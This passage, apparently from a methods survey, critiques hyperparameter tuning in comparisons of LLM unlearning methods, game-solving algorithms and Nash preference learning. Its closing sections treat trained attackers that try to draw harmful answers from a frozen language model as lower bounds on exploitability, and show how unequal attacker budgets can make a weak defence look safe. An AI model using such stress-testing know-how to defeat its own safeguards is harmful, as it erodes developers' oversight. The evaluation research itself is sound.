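A2 is not on method A's frontier because A3 both forgets more and retains more. The frontiers for methods A and B cross somewhere between 70% and 95% forgetting. Method A is better up to 70%, and method B is much better at 95%.

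If we pick one configuration per method by the average of the two scores, we compare A3, at 80, with B3, at 87.5, and B wins. If we instead require at least 90% utility, we compare A3 with B1, and A wins because it forgets 70% while B forgets only 40%. Both results are correct under their own selection rules. Someone removing a dangerous capability probably needs 95% forgetting, while someone making a small correction to a widely used model may care more about utility.

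The area under the frontier summarizes it in one number. If we assign each level of forgetting the best utility that the method reaches at that level or beyond, A's area is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60, or 0.82, and B's is 0.84. The areas are almost equal even though A and B suit different purposes, so the area can't replace the curve when frontiers cross.

### Nine runs for one hyperparameter or two

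Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, report frontiers for this reason. They propose a method called PINT and compare it with six others. PINT reduces the information that the model's internal values carry about the next token of the text to be forgotten, and a constant λ sets how strongly it forgets.

They fixed the number of runs in only one experiment, giving each method nine. The experiment used a 2.7-billion-parameter model that earlier researchers had pretrained with random noise added to some training sequences. A statistical test can detect whether the model still carries traces of that noise, and successful unlearning should make them undetectable. Plain gradient ascent has no retain term and only a learning rate to tune, so its nine runs tested nine learning rates. Every other method combined three learning rates with three values of one other hyperparameter.

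PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the original utility, and the best of the other methods kept 63%. Each method got nine runs, but the searches weren't quite equal. The runs for PINT covered both of the hyperparameters that Shkabrii and colleagues tune for it. For NPO, they varied the learning rate and β but not the retain weight, which they tuned on other benchmarks. For SimNPO, they left several hyperparameters fixed. These differences are unlikely to explain the 28-point gap on their own, but a larger search might have narrowed it.

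On the same four GPUs, one run took about 8 minutes with gradient ascent, 20 with PINT and 23 with NPO, so PINT's advantage over NPO didn't come from longer runs.

Shkabrii and colleagues evaluated each run every 25 steps, which gave them many more points than runs. The training times imply about 200 steps per run, or 8 checkpoints per run and 72 per method. Using intermediate checkpoints suits unlearning because stopping earlier is another way to forget less. But a frontier consists of the best points, so it has the same selection bias as a best score. The noise test used only 48 sequences, and chance moves its result by about 0.08 on a scale where 1 means perfectly detectable. Some of the checkpoints that seem to have forgotten completely may therefore have scored well by chance.

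On the other benchmarks, Shkabrii and colleagues started from published settings and widened each method's ranges until the runs ranged from almost no change to the target level of forgetting. This is a version of tuning to a plateau, and it addresses the problem of best values falling at the edge of a range. They tried about 2,400 settings in all, with no fixed number per method. PINT's average area was 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90. Methods with more settings had more chances to raise their frontiers, so a difference of 0.05 is less reliable than it would be if every method had the same number of settings.

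Researchers who plot a frontier also have to choose how to measure forgetting. On a set of BBC news articles, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the articles as badly as a retrained model. When Shkabrii and colleagues instead measured whether the same models could reproduce the articles word for word, PINT kept 91% of its utility on reaching the retrained model's level, gradient ascent kept 83% and RMU kept 68%.

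The measure of utility matters just as much. In another test, models had to forget the occupations of invented people but remember the same people's university subjects. RMU removed the occupations, but accuracy on the subjects fell from 99% to 19%. With PINT, it stayed at 97%. A utility test on unrelated knowledge could have missed this damage.

### Shared settings in multimodal unlearning

Unlearning studies on multimodal models, which take images as well as text, often run every method with the same settings. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* They scored methods by accuracy on retained concepts minus accuracy on forgotten ones, using images and questions not seen in training. With a shared learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly beat KL Min, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model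 on retained data. With a shared rate of 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin.

Chew and colleagues then searched each method's settings separately and compared nine methods on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Gradient difference came first on LLaVA-1.5-7B and second on Qwen3-VL-8B. KL Min came third on LLaVA and RMU fifth, so their order at the best settings found matched their order at the higher shared rate.

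Searching hyperparameters separately for each method doesn't guarantee that each is tuned well. On Qwen, the configuration selected for KL Min reduced the model's accuracy on the concepts it was meant to forget by only 2–3%. KL Min had also done almost nothing on LLaVA at the lower learning rate, so its search range for Qwen may have stopped too low. Alternatively, stronger settings may have damaged retained knowledge too much to be selected.

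The selection score affects this ranking because it does not penalize forgetting too much and it counts improvement on retained concepts as a success. After gradient difference, LLaVA scored 0% on multiple-choice text questions about the forgotten concepts, although random guessing would get some right. IDK, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" about forgotten concepts, raised LLaVA's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about retained images from 40% to 88%, presumably because it also trained the model on answers of that kind.

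The ranking on LLaVA changes if any improvement over the original model counts as zero. Gradient difference stays first, with a score of about 49 instead of 61, but IDK drops from second to fourth, just behind SCRUB. Shkabrii and colleagues cap utility this way when they calculate areas, because NPO and another method had exceeded the original model's utility on TOFU by training on answers that were also in the utility test.

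### Whether forgetting has to damage other knowledge

Chew and colleagues argue that a trade-off frontier can reach complete forgetting at full utility for knowledge added by fine-tuning, but not for knowledge from pretraining. Reversing the fine-tuning restores the earlier model, so the added knowledge can be removed without any loss.

For pretrained knowledge, suppose that forgetting means lowering the model's score on the target by γ, and that moving the weights by a distance d changes that score by at most Kd. The weights must then move at least γ/K. Suppose also that the original model is nearly optimal on other knowledge, so that moving a distance d improves it by at most ε₀d but always carries a penalty of at least μd²/2. If γ/K is more than 2ε₀/μ, the penalty is larger than any possible improvement, and the loss of other knowledge is at least

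μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends mostly on the penalty assumption, which is that moving the weights in any direction harms other knowledge. This rules out in advance a change that affects only the target. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong.

Their experiments support the distinction better than their proof does. When NPO was run with identical settings, accuracy on facts learned in fine-tuning collapsed within the first pass over the data, while accuracy on facts learned in pretraining fell much more slowly. Settings tuned to unlearn facts about invented authors may therefore fail to unlearn real facts learned in pretraining.

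### Three values for every hyperparameter

In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on a multimodal benchmark about invented people. Where possible, they searched at least three values for each of a method's main hyperparameters. If they tried every combination, a method with one such hyperparameter could get as few as 3 configurations, while a method with three would get at least 27.

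This rule gives every hyperparameter an equally fine search, so a method with many of them isn't searched more sparsely. It is also fairer than running every method with the same settings. But three values give only a coarse search of a learning rate.

The larger problem is selection bias, because Chen and colleagues chose each method's configuration by its average forgetting and utility scores on the same data they used to report results. If random error in the selection score had a standard deviation of 0.005, luck would add about 0.010 to the top score among 27 equally good configurations and 0.004 to the top score among 3. That difference could reorder the top three methods, whose selection scores are within 0.007 of each other. Chew and colleagues avoided this bias by selecting configurations on training examples and reporting results on new ones.

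The published scores also suggest that some searches left out settings that barely change the model. The model before unlearning scores 0.687 for forgetting and 0.421 for utility, an average of 0.554. Any method with a low enough learning rate should leave the model almost unchanged and score about the same. Yet the configuration selected for gradient ascent averages 0.420, and the one for SMFA, which adds and subtracts model weights, averages 0.430. The search ranges for both methods probably started too high, so the comparison understates their performance even by its own measure.

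Gradient difference and MIP-Editor, which edits selected neurons, tied for the highest overall score, at 0.647. This score is the plain average of forgetting, utility and robustness to attacks. The model before unlearning scores 0.622, higher than three of the ten methods, and the retrained model scores 0.638, lower than three of them. Only 0.025 separates the model before unlearning from the top methods, so small differences in tuning matter a lot.

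Averaging also lets a strong score offset a weak one. Gradient difference had the second-lowest score against membership inference attacks, but that score counts for only a ninth of the total. Dorna and colleagues used a harmonic mean with a one-third weight on privacy, and the low privacy score was enough to put gradient difference last.

I would call this search reasonable for finding usable settings but not fair enough to rank methods that finish close together.

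### The cost of tuning with two goals

Drawing a whole frontier takes much more compute than finding one good configuration. The roughly 2,400 settings in *Forget What Comes Next* took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, mostly for models with at most 7 billion parameters. For its largest model, which has 70 billion, the paper reports results for PINT but not for any competing method.

Evaluation can take longer than training. When Shkabrii and colleagues used gradient difference to make the small Llama model forget 20 TOFU authors, training took 31 seconds and evaluation took about 3 minutes. At that rate, 27 configurations would need 14 minutes of training and 83 minutes of evaluation. On the news articles, training took about 41 minutes and evaluation took under 3, so faster evaluation would save little time.

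When evaluation uses most of the budget, researchers can search with one quick measure and run the full set of tests only on the finalists, but the quick measure has to track real forgetting. Dorna and colleagues tested such measures on 30 models that had learned the target facts and 30 that hadn't. Given a random model from each group, word overlap with the correct answer identified the one that had learned the facts 79% of the time. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest, did so 92% of the time.

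The best quick-to-compute measure can differ between tasks. In a similar test on multimodal models, Chen and colleagues found that word overlap was right 87% of the time and multiple-choice accuracy 60%, when random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A search guided by multiple-choice accuracy alone could easily pick the wrong configuration for any method in that setting.

Saving the trained models also makes a search more useful. Dorna and colleagues released more than 450 of theirs, including the unlearned models from their comparison, so anyone who disagrees with their selection metric can apply a different one without retraining the models.

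## Exploitability and the games in which it can be computed

Rankings of unlearning methods can change with the score researchers tune for, because no single score covers everything they want. Two-player zero-sum games have a widely accepted worst-case score, exploitability, which researchers can compute exactly in small enough games. Studies of these games therefore show how a comparison with matched tuning budgets works when researchers agree on the measure.

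### From best responses to exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's winnings are the other's losses. A policy gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. Let J(π₁, π₂) be player 1's average payoff when player 1 uses policy π₁ and player 2 uses π₂, so player 2's average payoff is −J. A best response is a policy with the highest average payoff against a fixed opponent. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain if only that player changes policy.

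A complete policy π has a part for each role, π₁ and π₂. Its exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent wins against it, on average over both roles:

expl(π) = ½ [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)].

The maximum is over all policies π₁′ the opponent could use as player 1, and the minimum is over all policies π₂′ it could use as player 2. Averaging over the two roles cancels any advantage the game gives one player. For example, Dark Hex is a connection game with hidden moves, and the first player can always win on a 3 by 3 board. An equilibrium policy therefore wins every game as player 1 and may lose every game as player 2, so its opponent's average payoff is zero.

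In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the opponent's average payoffs against three policies are as follows.

| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Mostly rock (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

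Both roles are the same in this game, so exploitability is the opponent's best payoff in each row. Against the second policy, paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

These three policies draw on average when they play each other. A tournament among them would rank them as equals, even though an opponent who always plays paper would beat one of them every time.

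The uniform policy also breaks even against a player who always chooses rock, although always choosing paper would win every game. Low exploitability limits how much a player can lose on average but doesn't show how much the player would win against weak opponents. Rudolph and colleagues argue that in complex games, policies with low exploitability tend to beat the opponents they meet in practice.

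### How a computer finds the best response

Once the opponent's policy is fixed, finding the best response is a one-player problem. The computer works backward from the end of the game, choosing the action with the highest average payoff at each information state (everything a player knows when making a decision). The calculation must cover every information state, so whether it is feasible depends on how many there are.

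Rudolph and colleagues list 24 earlier papers on learning algorithms for games with hidden information. The largest game for which any of these papers reported exact exploitability had about 25,000 information states, and many of them used Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with 936 information states. Success in such small games mostly requires learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations, whereas in a large game a network must play well in situations it has never seen.

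They therefore wrote software for five games with 6 to 27 million information states: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players can't see each other's moves. The versions differ in whether a player who tries an occupied cell may try again or loses the turn.

The software represents the two players' policies as vectors x and y, so player 1's average payoff is xᵀAy, where A is the payoff matrix. It calculates Ay once, then finds the best x in a single backward pass. This representation is about 1,000 times smaller than the full game tree, and the software computes the entries of A as needed instead of storing them. Each calculation takes less than two minutes. On a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory, OpenSpiel, the standard library for such games, ran out of memory on all five.

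### Seven algorithms with the same search

Researchers had reason to doubt that ordinary reinforcement learning could work in these games. When a policy trains against itself in rock-paper-scissors, it can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without settling on the uniform mix. Many researchers therefore adapted algorithms that provably approach an equilibrium in small games.

In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. Double oracle keeps a list of policies, finds the equilibrium among them, and adds a best response to that equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimization tracks how much better other actions would have done at each information state.

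Rudolph and colleagues proposed that generic policy gradient methods such as PPO, if properly tuned, do at least as well as neural-network versions of these algorithms. They compared seven algorithms.

| Algorithm | Approach | Hyperparameters tuned |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | fictitious play | 13 |
| PSRO | double oracle | 8 |
| ESCHER | counterfactual regret minimization | 9 |
| R-NaD | policy gradient designed for these games | 7 |
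| PPO | generic policy gradient | 8 |
| PPG | generic policy gradient | 15 |
| MMD | generic policy gradient | 9 |

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) had already done well in such games. It rewards winning, penalizes distance from a fixed policy such as uniform play, and limits the size of each update. PPO and PPG have components with similar effects, so the researchers expected them to work too.

For every combination of algorithm and game, they tried 50 random configurations with 3 seeds each. They then took the 5 configurations with the lowest average exploitability and ran each with 10 fresh seeds, which avoids selection bias in the final scores. The number of runs was

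tuning: 7 × 5 × 50 × 3 = 5,250

evaluation: 7 × 5 × 5 × 10 = 1,750.

Each run lasted 10 million game steps. The 7,000 runs took more than 345,000 CPU-hours, or about 49 per run. The study matched the number of configurations, seeds and steps, but not compute, since some algorithms need more computation per step.

### Whether the search was fair to the rivals

The researchers expected NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER to lose, and they tuned those algorithms themselves. They acknowledge that their tuning therefore needs careful scrutiny, so they published every default value with its source and the results of all 7,000 runs.

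They built each algorithm's search space from its default values, mostly those in the software where they found it. For each configuration, they multiplied the default of each tuned hyperparameter by a random power of two between 1/8 and 8. For some hyperparameters that can't exceed 1, they used the random number as an exponent on the default instead. Every algorithm used the same network size and the Adam optimizer. This rule gives each hyperparameter an equally wide range, but it makes the result depend heavily on the defaults.

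The least neutral default was the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards random play. Popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 for policy gradient methods. The researchers started from 0.05, a value based on earlier work on MMD, so the search for PPO, PPG and MMD ranged from 0.00625 to 0.4. The best average results came from values between 0.05 and 0.2, a range that contains three of the seven possible values. If the search had started from 0.01, only one possible value would have been in that range, and if it had started from 0, every value would have been 0.

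The generic methods therefore benefited from experience with similar games, while most of NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc hold'em. But good defaults alone can't explain the ranking, because ESCHER's came mainly from its inventors' settings for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a larger version of Dark Hex, and it was still uncompetitive in all five games. The number of hyperparameters can't explain it either, because PPG had the most and did about as well as PPO, while R-NaD had the fewest and usually did worse.

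The researchers also checked whether one of PSRO's ranges was too low. In a second search on the four board games, they trained each best response for 20 times as many games, and the results got worse. In one version of Dark Hex, the best 10% of configurations had an exploitability of 0.75 or less in the first search and 0.93 or less in the second. When the number of steps is fixed, training each best response for longer means training fewer of them.

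### What the comparison found

PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in most games, though several of its configurations solved the easier version of Dark Hex with some seeds and failed with others.

Rudolph and colleagues also had the algorithms play each other and found a similar pattern. The generic methods beat or tied the others and were roughly even among themselves. This agreement doesn't show that tuning by head-to-head results would have picked equally good configurations, because the researchers had already used exploitability to choose which policies would play.

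They write that the results "unambiguously support" their hypothesis but stress that they haven't proved it. Four of the five games are fairly similar. The study included only one algorithm each for fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimization, although dozens of variants exist. For the first two, it used the original versions. Good settings for the losing algorithms may be far from the defaults or require changing many values at once. The search also left out non-numerical choices, such as the type of optimizer. Preliminary tests suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps, so longer training might change the algorithms' ranking.

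These limits seem right to me. The study gives strong evidence that earlier papers underestimated PPO, but weaker evidence that the rival methods are worse in general.

### What an exact worst-case score adds

Exploitability gives researchers one number to minimize when they tune. If they tune by head-to-head results, they have to choose opponents, and a configuration that beats one opponent may lose to another. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may be one reason earlier researchers tuned PPO badly.

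An exact score also removes one source of noise. A win rate measured over 500 games would vary if another 500 were played, but a fixed policy has only one exploitability. Results still vary between training seeds, but researchers can account for that with fresh seeds and don't need a separate set of test games.

Exploitability also has a known optimum, so it shows how far even the best method is from perfect play. The generic methods won the comparison but were far from solving the games. MMD's estimated exploitability in one version of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe was still about 0.14, while a version of regret minimization that uses no neural network and stores a separate strategy for every information state reached about 0.001 or less in the four board games.

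Authors can also compare a new algorithm's exploitability with published values for the same game without rerunning the old algorithms, provided that the training budgets match and the papers define exploitability in the same way.

### Why language models lack such a score

Computing an exact best response requires knowing the payoff of every possible action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token responses to a single prompt. By comparison, the largest of the five games has 27 million information states.

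The payoffs are also uncertain. The rules of Hex determine who has won, but a person or another model has to judge which of two responses is better. If the judge is a model, the best response might win by exploiting the judge's mistakes. High exploitability could then reflect a weakness in the judge rather than in the policy.

Many training goals don't involve a zero-sum game. A model that learns to predict text or solve maths problems has no opponent. Attacks on a model's safety training come closer, because the attacker succeeds when the model fails. But a model could resist every attack by refusing every request, and developers also want useful answers.

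### Preferences as a game

Preference learning is one part of language model training that does fit the definition. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer the judge prefers wins. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues recount in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that Dudík and colleagues proposed this kind of game in 2015 for a simpler learning problem, and that Munos and colleagues named the approach Nash learning from human feedback in 2023.

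Its main motivation is that group preferences can be circular. Suppose three people each rank three answers from best to worst: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The usual reward model gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that a judge prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)). This model can't represent the group's preferences because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

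The game still has an equilibrium, which is to give each answer a third of the time. By definition, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

Papers on this approach usually measure the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap. If P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that the judge prefers π's answer, the gap is

DualGap(π) = max P(π′ ≻ π) − min P(π ≻ π″),

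with the maximum and minimum over all possible opponents. One policy's win is the other's loss, so the gap equals 2 max P(π′ ≻ π) − 1. In the example, a policy that always answers A loses to C two-thirds of the time, so its gap is 1/3.

The duality gap omits the factor of ½ in exploitability, so it is twice as large on the same payoffs. But win probabilities run from 0 to 1, half the range of the −1 to 1 payoffs in rock-paper-scissors, so the two differences cancel. With a draw counted as half a win, the mostly-rock policy has a duality gap of 0.25, the same as its exploitability in the table. Tiapkin and colleagues use half the duality gap, which would be 0.125 for this policy. Readers need to check the definitions before comparing such numbers across papers.

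### Exact gaps for 10 or 100 responses

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, propose a training method meant to reach the equilibrium without going round in circles. In its simplest form, the policy has one score θ for each response, and a higher score makes the response more likely. Write Pπ for the list of every response's win rate against the policy π. EGPO makes two updates:

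θ_trial = (1 − ηβ)θ + η(βθ_ref + Pπ)

θ_new = (1 − ηβ)θ + η(βθ_ref + Pπ_trial).

Here η is the learning rate, and β sets how strongly the scores are pulled toward those of the reference model. The first update is a trial step against the current policy. The second starts again from the old scores and responds to the trial policy. The policy is thus updated against an estimate of its opponent's next policy, which dampens the cycling.

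Zhou and colleagues prove that the duality gap shrinks exponentially if the learning rate η is at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With 10 responses, the limit is about 0.05. With the 10²⁵⁰ possible responses of a language model, the limit is effectively zero, so the proof does not cover any learning rate a developer could use.

The EGPO paper reports the gap for invented games in which every pair of responses has a random win probability, with 10 responses for simple policies and 100 for small neural networks. In the 10-response games with exact updates, the gap fell at the predicted exponential rate, and EGPO was among the fastest of the five methods tested. All five used the same learning rate in each comparison. Computing the gap exactly doesn't make that comparison fair, because another method might have been faster with a learning rate chosen for it.

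The plotted gap is also measured in a modified game that penalizes moving away from the reference model. A policy that is unbeatable in that game can still lose in the original one. With 10 responses, a penalty weight of β = 0.01 and a uniform reference model, a bound in the paper's proof allows such a policy a gap of up to about 0.05 in the original game.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested EGPO on a different invented game, in which the preferences change with a random context and a neural network has to generalize across contexts. They found that EGPO's two-step update wasn't enough to keep training stable. Their own method, Nash Prox, which adds a pull toward a slow-moving average of the model's weights, did best over 25 seeds. Each paper's own method was therefore the best or among the best in a game designed for that paper.

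For language models, Tiapkin and colleagues reported win rates from a judge instead of the gap. They left out EGPO and Nash-MD, the method from Munos and colleagues, because they estimated that the available implementations would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. At that rate, the 50 configurations that Rudolph and colleagues gave each algorithm would take about 50,000 GPU-hours per method.

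### The equilibrium among 64 sampled answers

A different approach is to shrink the game until it can be solved. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, do this without any training. For each prompt, they sample N answers from a model and have a preference model compare every pair. They solve a linear program for the equilibrium among those answers and draw the final answer at random with the equilibrium probabilities. With N = 64, this takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

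If the preference model is right about the sampled answers, none of them can exploit the resulting policy, but it may still lose to an answer outside the sample. For example, if someone samples actions in rock-paper-scissors and gets only rock and scissors, the equilibrium of the smaller game is to always play rock. Its exploitability is 0 in that game and 1 in the full game, where paper beats it. Double oracle would search the full game for a best response and add paper, but nobody can search all of a language model's possible answers this way.

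Hosseini and colleagues prove a limit on the gap in the full game. Let ε be the typical error of the preference model on pairs of sampled answers, and let C be a measure of how poorly the samples cover the possible answers. By their definition, C works out to 1 divided by the probability of the least likely answer. The duality gap is then at most

3εC, provided that N is at least 4C log(2/ε).

The gap can never be more than 1, so this limit is informative only if εC is less than 1/3. For ε = 0.05, 64 samples satisfy the condition only if C is at most about 4.3, which means every possible answer has a probability of at least 23%, so there can be at most four answers. A language model has vastly more. A better algorithm wouldn't help much in the worst case, because the paper also proves that, when ε is small enough, no method can always keep the gap below about εC/2.8.

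The experiments therefore measure win rates instead, with a separate language model comparing the chosen answers with reference answers on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. Solving for the equilibrium among 64 answers raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on general helpfulness, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on following instructions. A faster approximate solver scored 0.4 to 2.1 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance with so few prompts. These gains show that the method picks better answers than a single random sample does, but they don't measure how close its policy is to an equilibrium of the full game.

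### What win rates reveal about the gap

A win rate gives a lower limit on the duality gap, because the strongest possible opponent does at least as well as any tested opponent. Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with EGPO and five other methods, with mostly the same settings. They used a second Gemma model, trained to predict preferences, as the judge and treated its verdicts as the truth. They picked each method's two best checkpoints by win rate against the starting model, then compared these checkpoints with each other.

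One EGPO checkpoint beat the starting model in 77.4% of comparisons, so the starting model's gap is at least 2 × 0.774 − 1, or about 0.55. The two checkpoints of MPO, the closest rival, lost to the same EGPO checkpoint in 52.1% and 53.1% of comparisons, so their gaps are at least about 0.04 and 0.06, before allowing for sampling error.

None of the rival models beat either EGPO checkpoint, so these comparisons show only that EGPO's exploitability is at least zero, which is true of every policy. Always playing rock would get the same lower bound in a tournament against the other two policies in the rock-paper-scissors table. Learning more about EGPO's worst case would require training an opponent specifically to beat it.

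## Trained attackers as a substitute for exploitability

Researchers who can't compute a best response to a policy can train one instead. They freeze the policy, train an opponent against it, and measure how much the opponent wins. Any standard reinforcement learning method can train the opponent, since only the opponent is learning.

Let g₁ be the trained opponent's average payoff as player 1 and g₂ its average payoff as player 2. Like a win rate, these payoffs give a lower bound on exploitability:

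expl(π) ≥ ½(g₁ + g₂).

For a language model, the opponent is a trained attacker, another model trained to make one fixed model fail. If the attacker gets harmful answers to 40% of a set of requests, the best possible attacker would succeed on at least 40% of them.

A high gain proves that the policy has a weakness, but a low gain could mean either that the policy is hard to exploit or that the attacker trained badly. Suppose the policy always plays rock, and the attacker trains with such a low learning rate that it still picks rock, paper and scissors about equally. The attacker breaks even, so the bound is 0, although the policy's exploitability is 1, the highest possible.

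### How the attacker's budget decides the ranking

A comparison of two defences depends on how well researchers tuned both the defences and the attackers used to test them. Researchers have little reason to tune the attacker they use on their own defence, just as they have little reason to tune a baseline, because a better attacker can only make their defence look worse.

In this invented example, half of all attacker configurations reach an attack success rate of 20% against defender A, and the other half reach 30%. Against defender B, 95% of configurations reach only 10%, but the other 5% find a serious weakness and reach 70%. If researchers try n random configurations and report the strongest attacker, the expected best scores are

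A: 30 − 10 × 0.5ⁿ

B: 70 − 60 × 0.95ⁿ.

| Attacker configurations tried | A, expected best attack (%) | B, expected best attack (%) | Chance of finding B's weakness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 5 |
| 5 | 29.7 | 23.6 | 23 |
| 50 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 92 |

B looks 6 points safer than A with 5 configurations each, but 35 points less safe with 50 each. Someone who tried 50 configurations on A and only 5 on B would also conclude that B is safer.

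Matching the attackers' budgets prevents that last mistake, but a matched search of 5 configurations still gives the wrong ranking. The search also has to be large enough that trying more configurations no longer changes the ranking. Selection bias can push the highest score above the true worst case, so researchers should measure the winning attacker again on new games or prompts.

### Learned best responses in games

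*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compared learned opponents with exact best responses. Its opponent simulates possible continuations of the game, guided by a neural network, and uses the frozen policy to work out which hidden cards or dice are likely. The reported gains are summed over both roles, which is twice the exploitability. A2C is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The last three rows are for no-limit Texas hold'em with only four kinds of action allowed.

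| Game | Policy tested | Learned opponent | Exact best response | Share found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random play | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94 |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97 |
| Leduc hold'em | Random play | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86 |
| Leduc hold'em | A2C | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93 |
| Texas hold'em | Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100 |
| Texas hold'em | Always call | 1.61 | 2.33 | 69 |
| Texas hold'em | Random play | 8.71 | 8.80 | 99 |

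The learned opponents came close to the true exploitability in most cases, but the share of it they found varied enough to distort comparisons between policies. In Leduc hold'em, the A2C policy looked 10% more exploitable than random play, when the true difference was under 1%. In Texas hold'em, always calling looked only slightly more exploitable than always folding, when it was about 55% more exploitable.

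Local best response, an older method for poker, uses a short search and a hand-written rule that assumes the opponent will keep calling. It found 99% of the possible gain against the policy that always calls, but only 65% against random play. Taking the higher of the two results for each policy gives about 99% or more in all three cases, so it helps to try several kinds of attacker.

Learned opponents also find weaknesses better than ordinary tournaments do. A near-equilibrium policy won an average of 0.72 per game against the A2C policy in Leduc hold'em, while the learned opponent won 2.23.

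Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against saved versions of a chess program they had trained with the AlphaZero method. The attacker learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training batches, but no version saved after 100,000 or more. A better attacker probably existed for those later versions, because the program with its full search could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but not at any stronger setting. The researchers think their attacker failed because it never won a game at the start and so had no successes to learn from.

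They tuned the attacker for the small card and dice games, where the number of simulations per move made a large difference. For chess and Go, they used published AlphaZero settings and reported their first working runs, because each experiment used 68 Google TPUs for a day. The chess result therefore reflects both a hard target and an untuned attacker, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

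In Go, the attacker learned to win, but mainly by exploiting how the software scores a finished game. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and counted the game as a loss for it. A measured gain is therefore a lower bound on exploitability only under the rules the software enforces, and researchers have to check that the attacker's wins are ones they care about.

The Go attacker needed much more training when the program had more time to search. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring a program's strength by how much training an attacker needs to find an exploit. In chess, a program that loses to one obscure line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, but the first program's weakness takes far longer to find.

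### Fixed attacker budgets in larger games

Two recent studies of games too large for exact calculation gave every method the same attacker budget. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a policy gradient method that penalizes moving away from a reference policy and periodically resets it to the current policy. They compared this method with NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD and MMD, all of which also appeared in Rudolph and colleagues' study. At each checkpoint in Liar's Dice, Battleship and no-limit hold'em, they trained a PPO opponent from scratch for 10,000 updates.

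The budget was equal but small, at 4% of the 250,000 updates the final policies received. The attackers also used the study's shared PPO settings, which include a bonus for random play. In any game, some best response picks a single action in each situation, so this bonus probably pulled the attackers away from their strongest play and made the bound looser.

In the large games, Yu and colleagues gave all methods the same learning rate and entropy coefficient instead of searching each rival's settings separately. They set the regularization strength to 0.2 because NashPG, R-NaD and MMD all did well with that value in two small poker games. As a check on the attackers, they also played the final policies against each other. NashPG beat NFSP, PSRO and R-NaD in all three games, but its average wins over MMD in Battleship (0.004) and Liar's Dice (0.008) were within one standard deviation of zero.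 This ranking broadly matched the one from the trained attackers, which is some evidence that the attacker-based ranking is correct.

Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, searched harder for exploits. Their method learns a model of the game and trains the policy partly in imagined games, so that it needs fewer real ones. They tested frozen policies in Goofspiel, a bidding game, with 13 cards and in Battleship on a 5 by 5 board. Against each policy, they trained ten PPO attackers in each role for 3,000 steps, without the bonus for random play. They then tested each attacker over 100,000 games and kept the strongest. Some of the results at the end of training, summed over both roles, are below.

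| Method | Goofspiel, best of 10 | Goofspiel, average of 10 | Battleship, best of 10 | Battleship, average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 | 0.684 | 1.022 | 0.831 |
| MMD with NashDreamer | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.612 |
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 0.279 | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| R-NaD with NashDreamer | 0.168 | 0.093 | 1.169 | 0.912 |

In Battleship, the strongest attackers won about 0.2 more than the average ones over both roles combined. Exploitability is half that sum, so a study with a single attacker seed would typically underestimate it by about 0.1 compared with one that uses the strongest attacker. Which of the two R-NaD versions ranks higher also depends on whether the strongest or the average attacker is used, though the gap between them is far smaller than the variation between training seeds in both cases.

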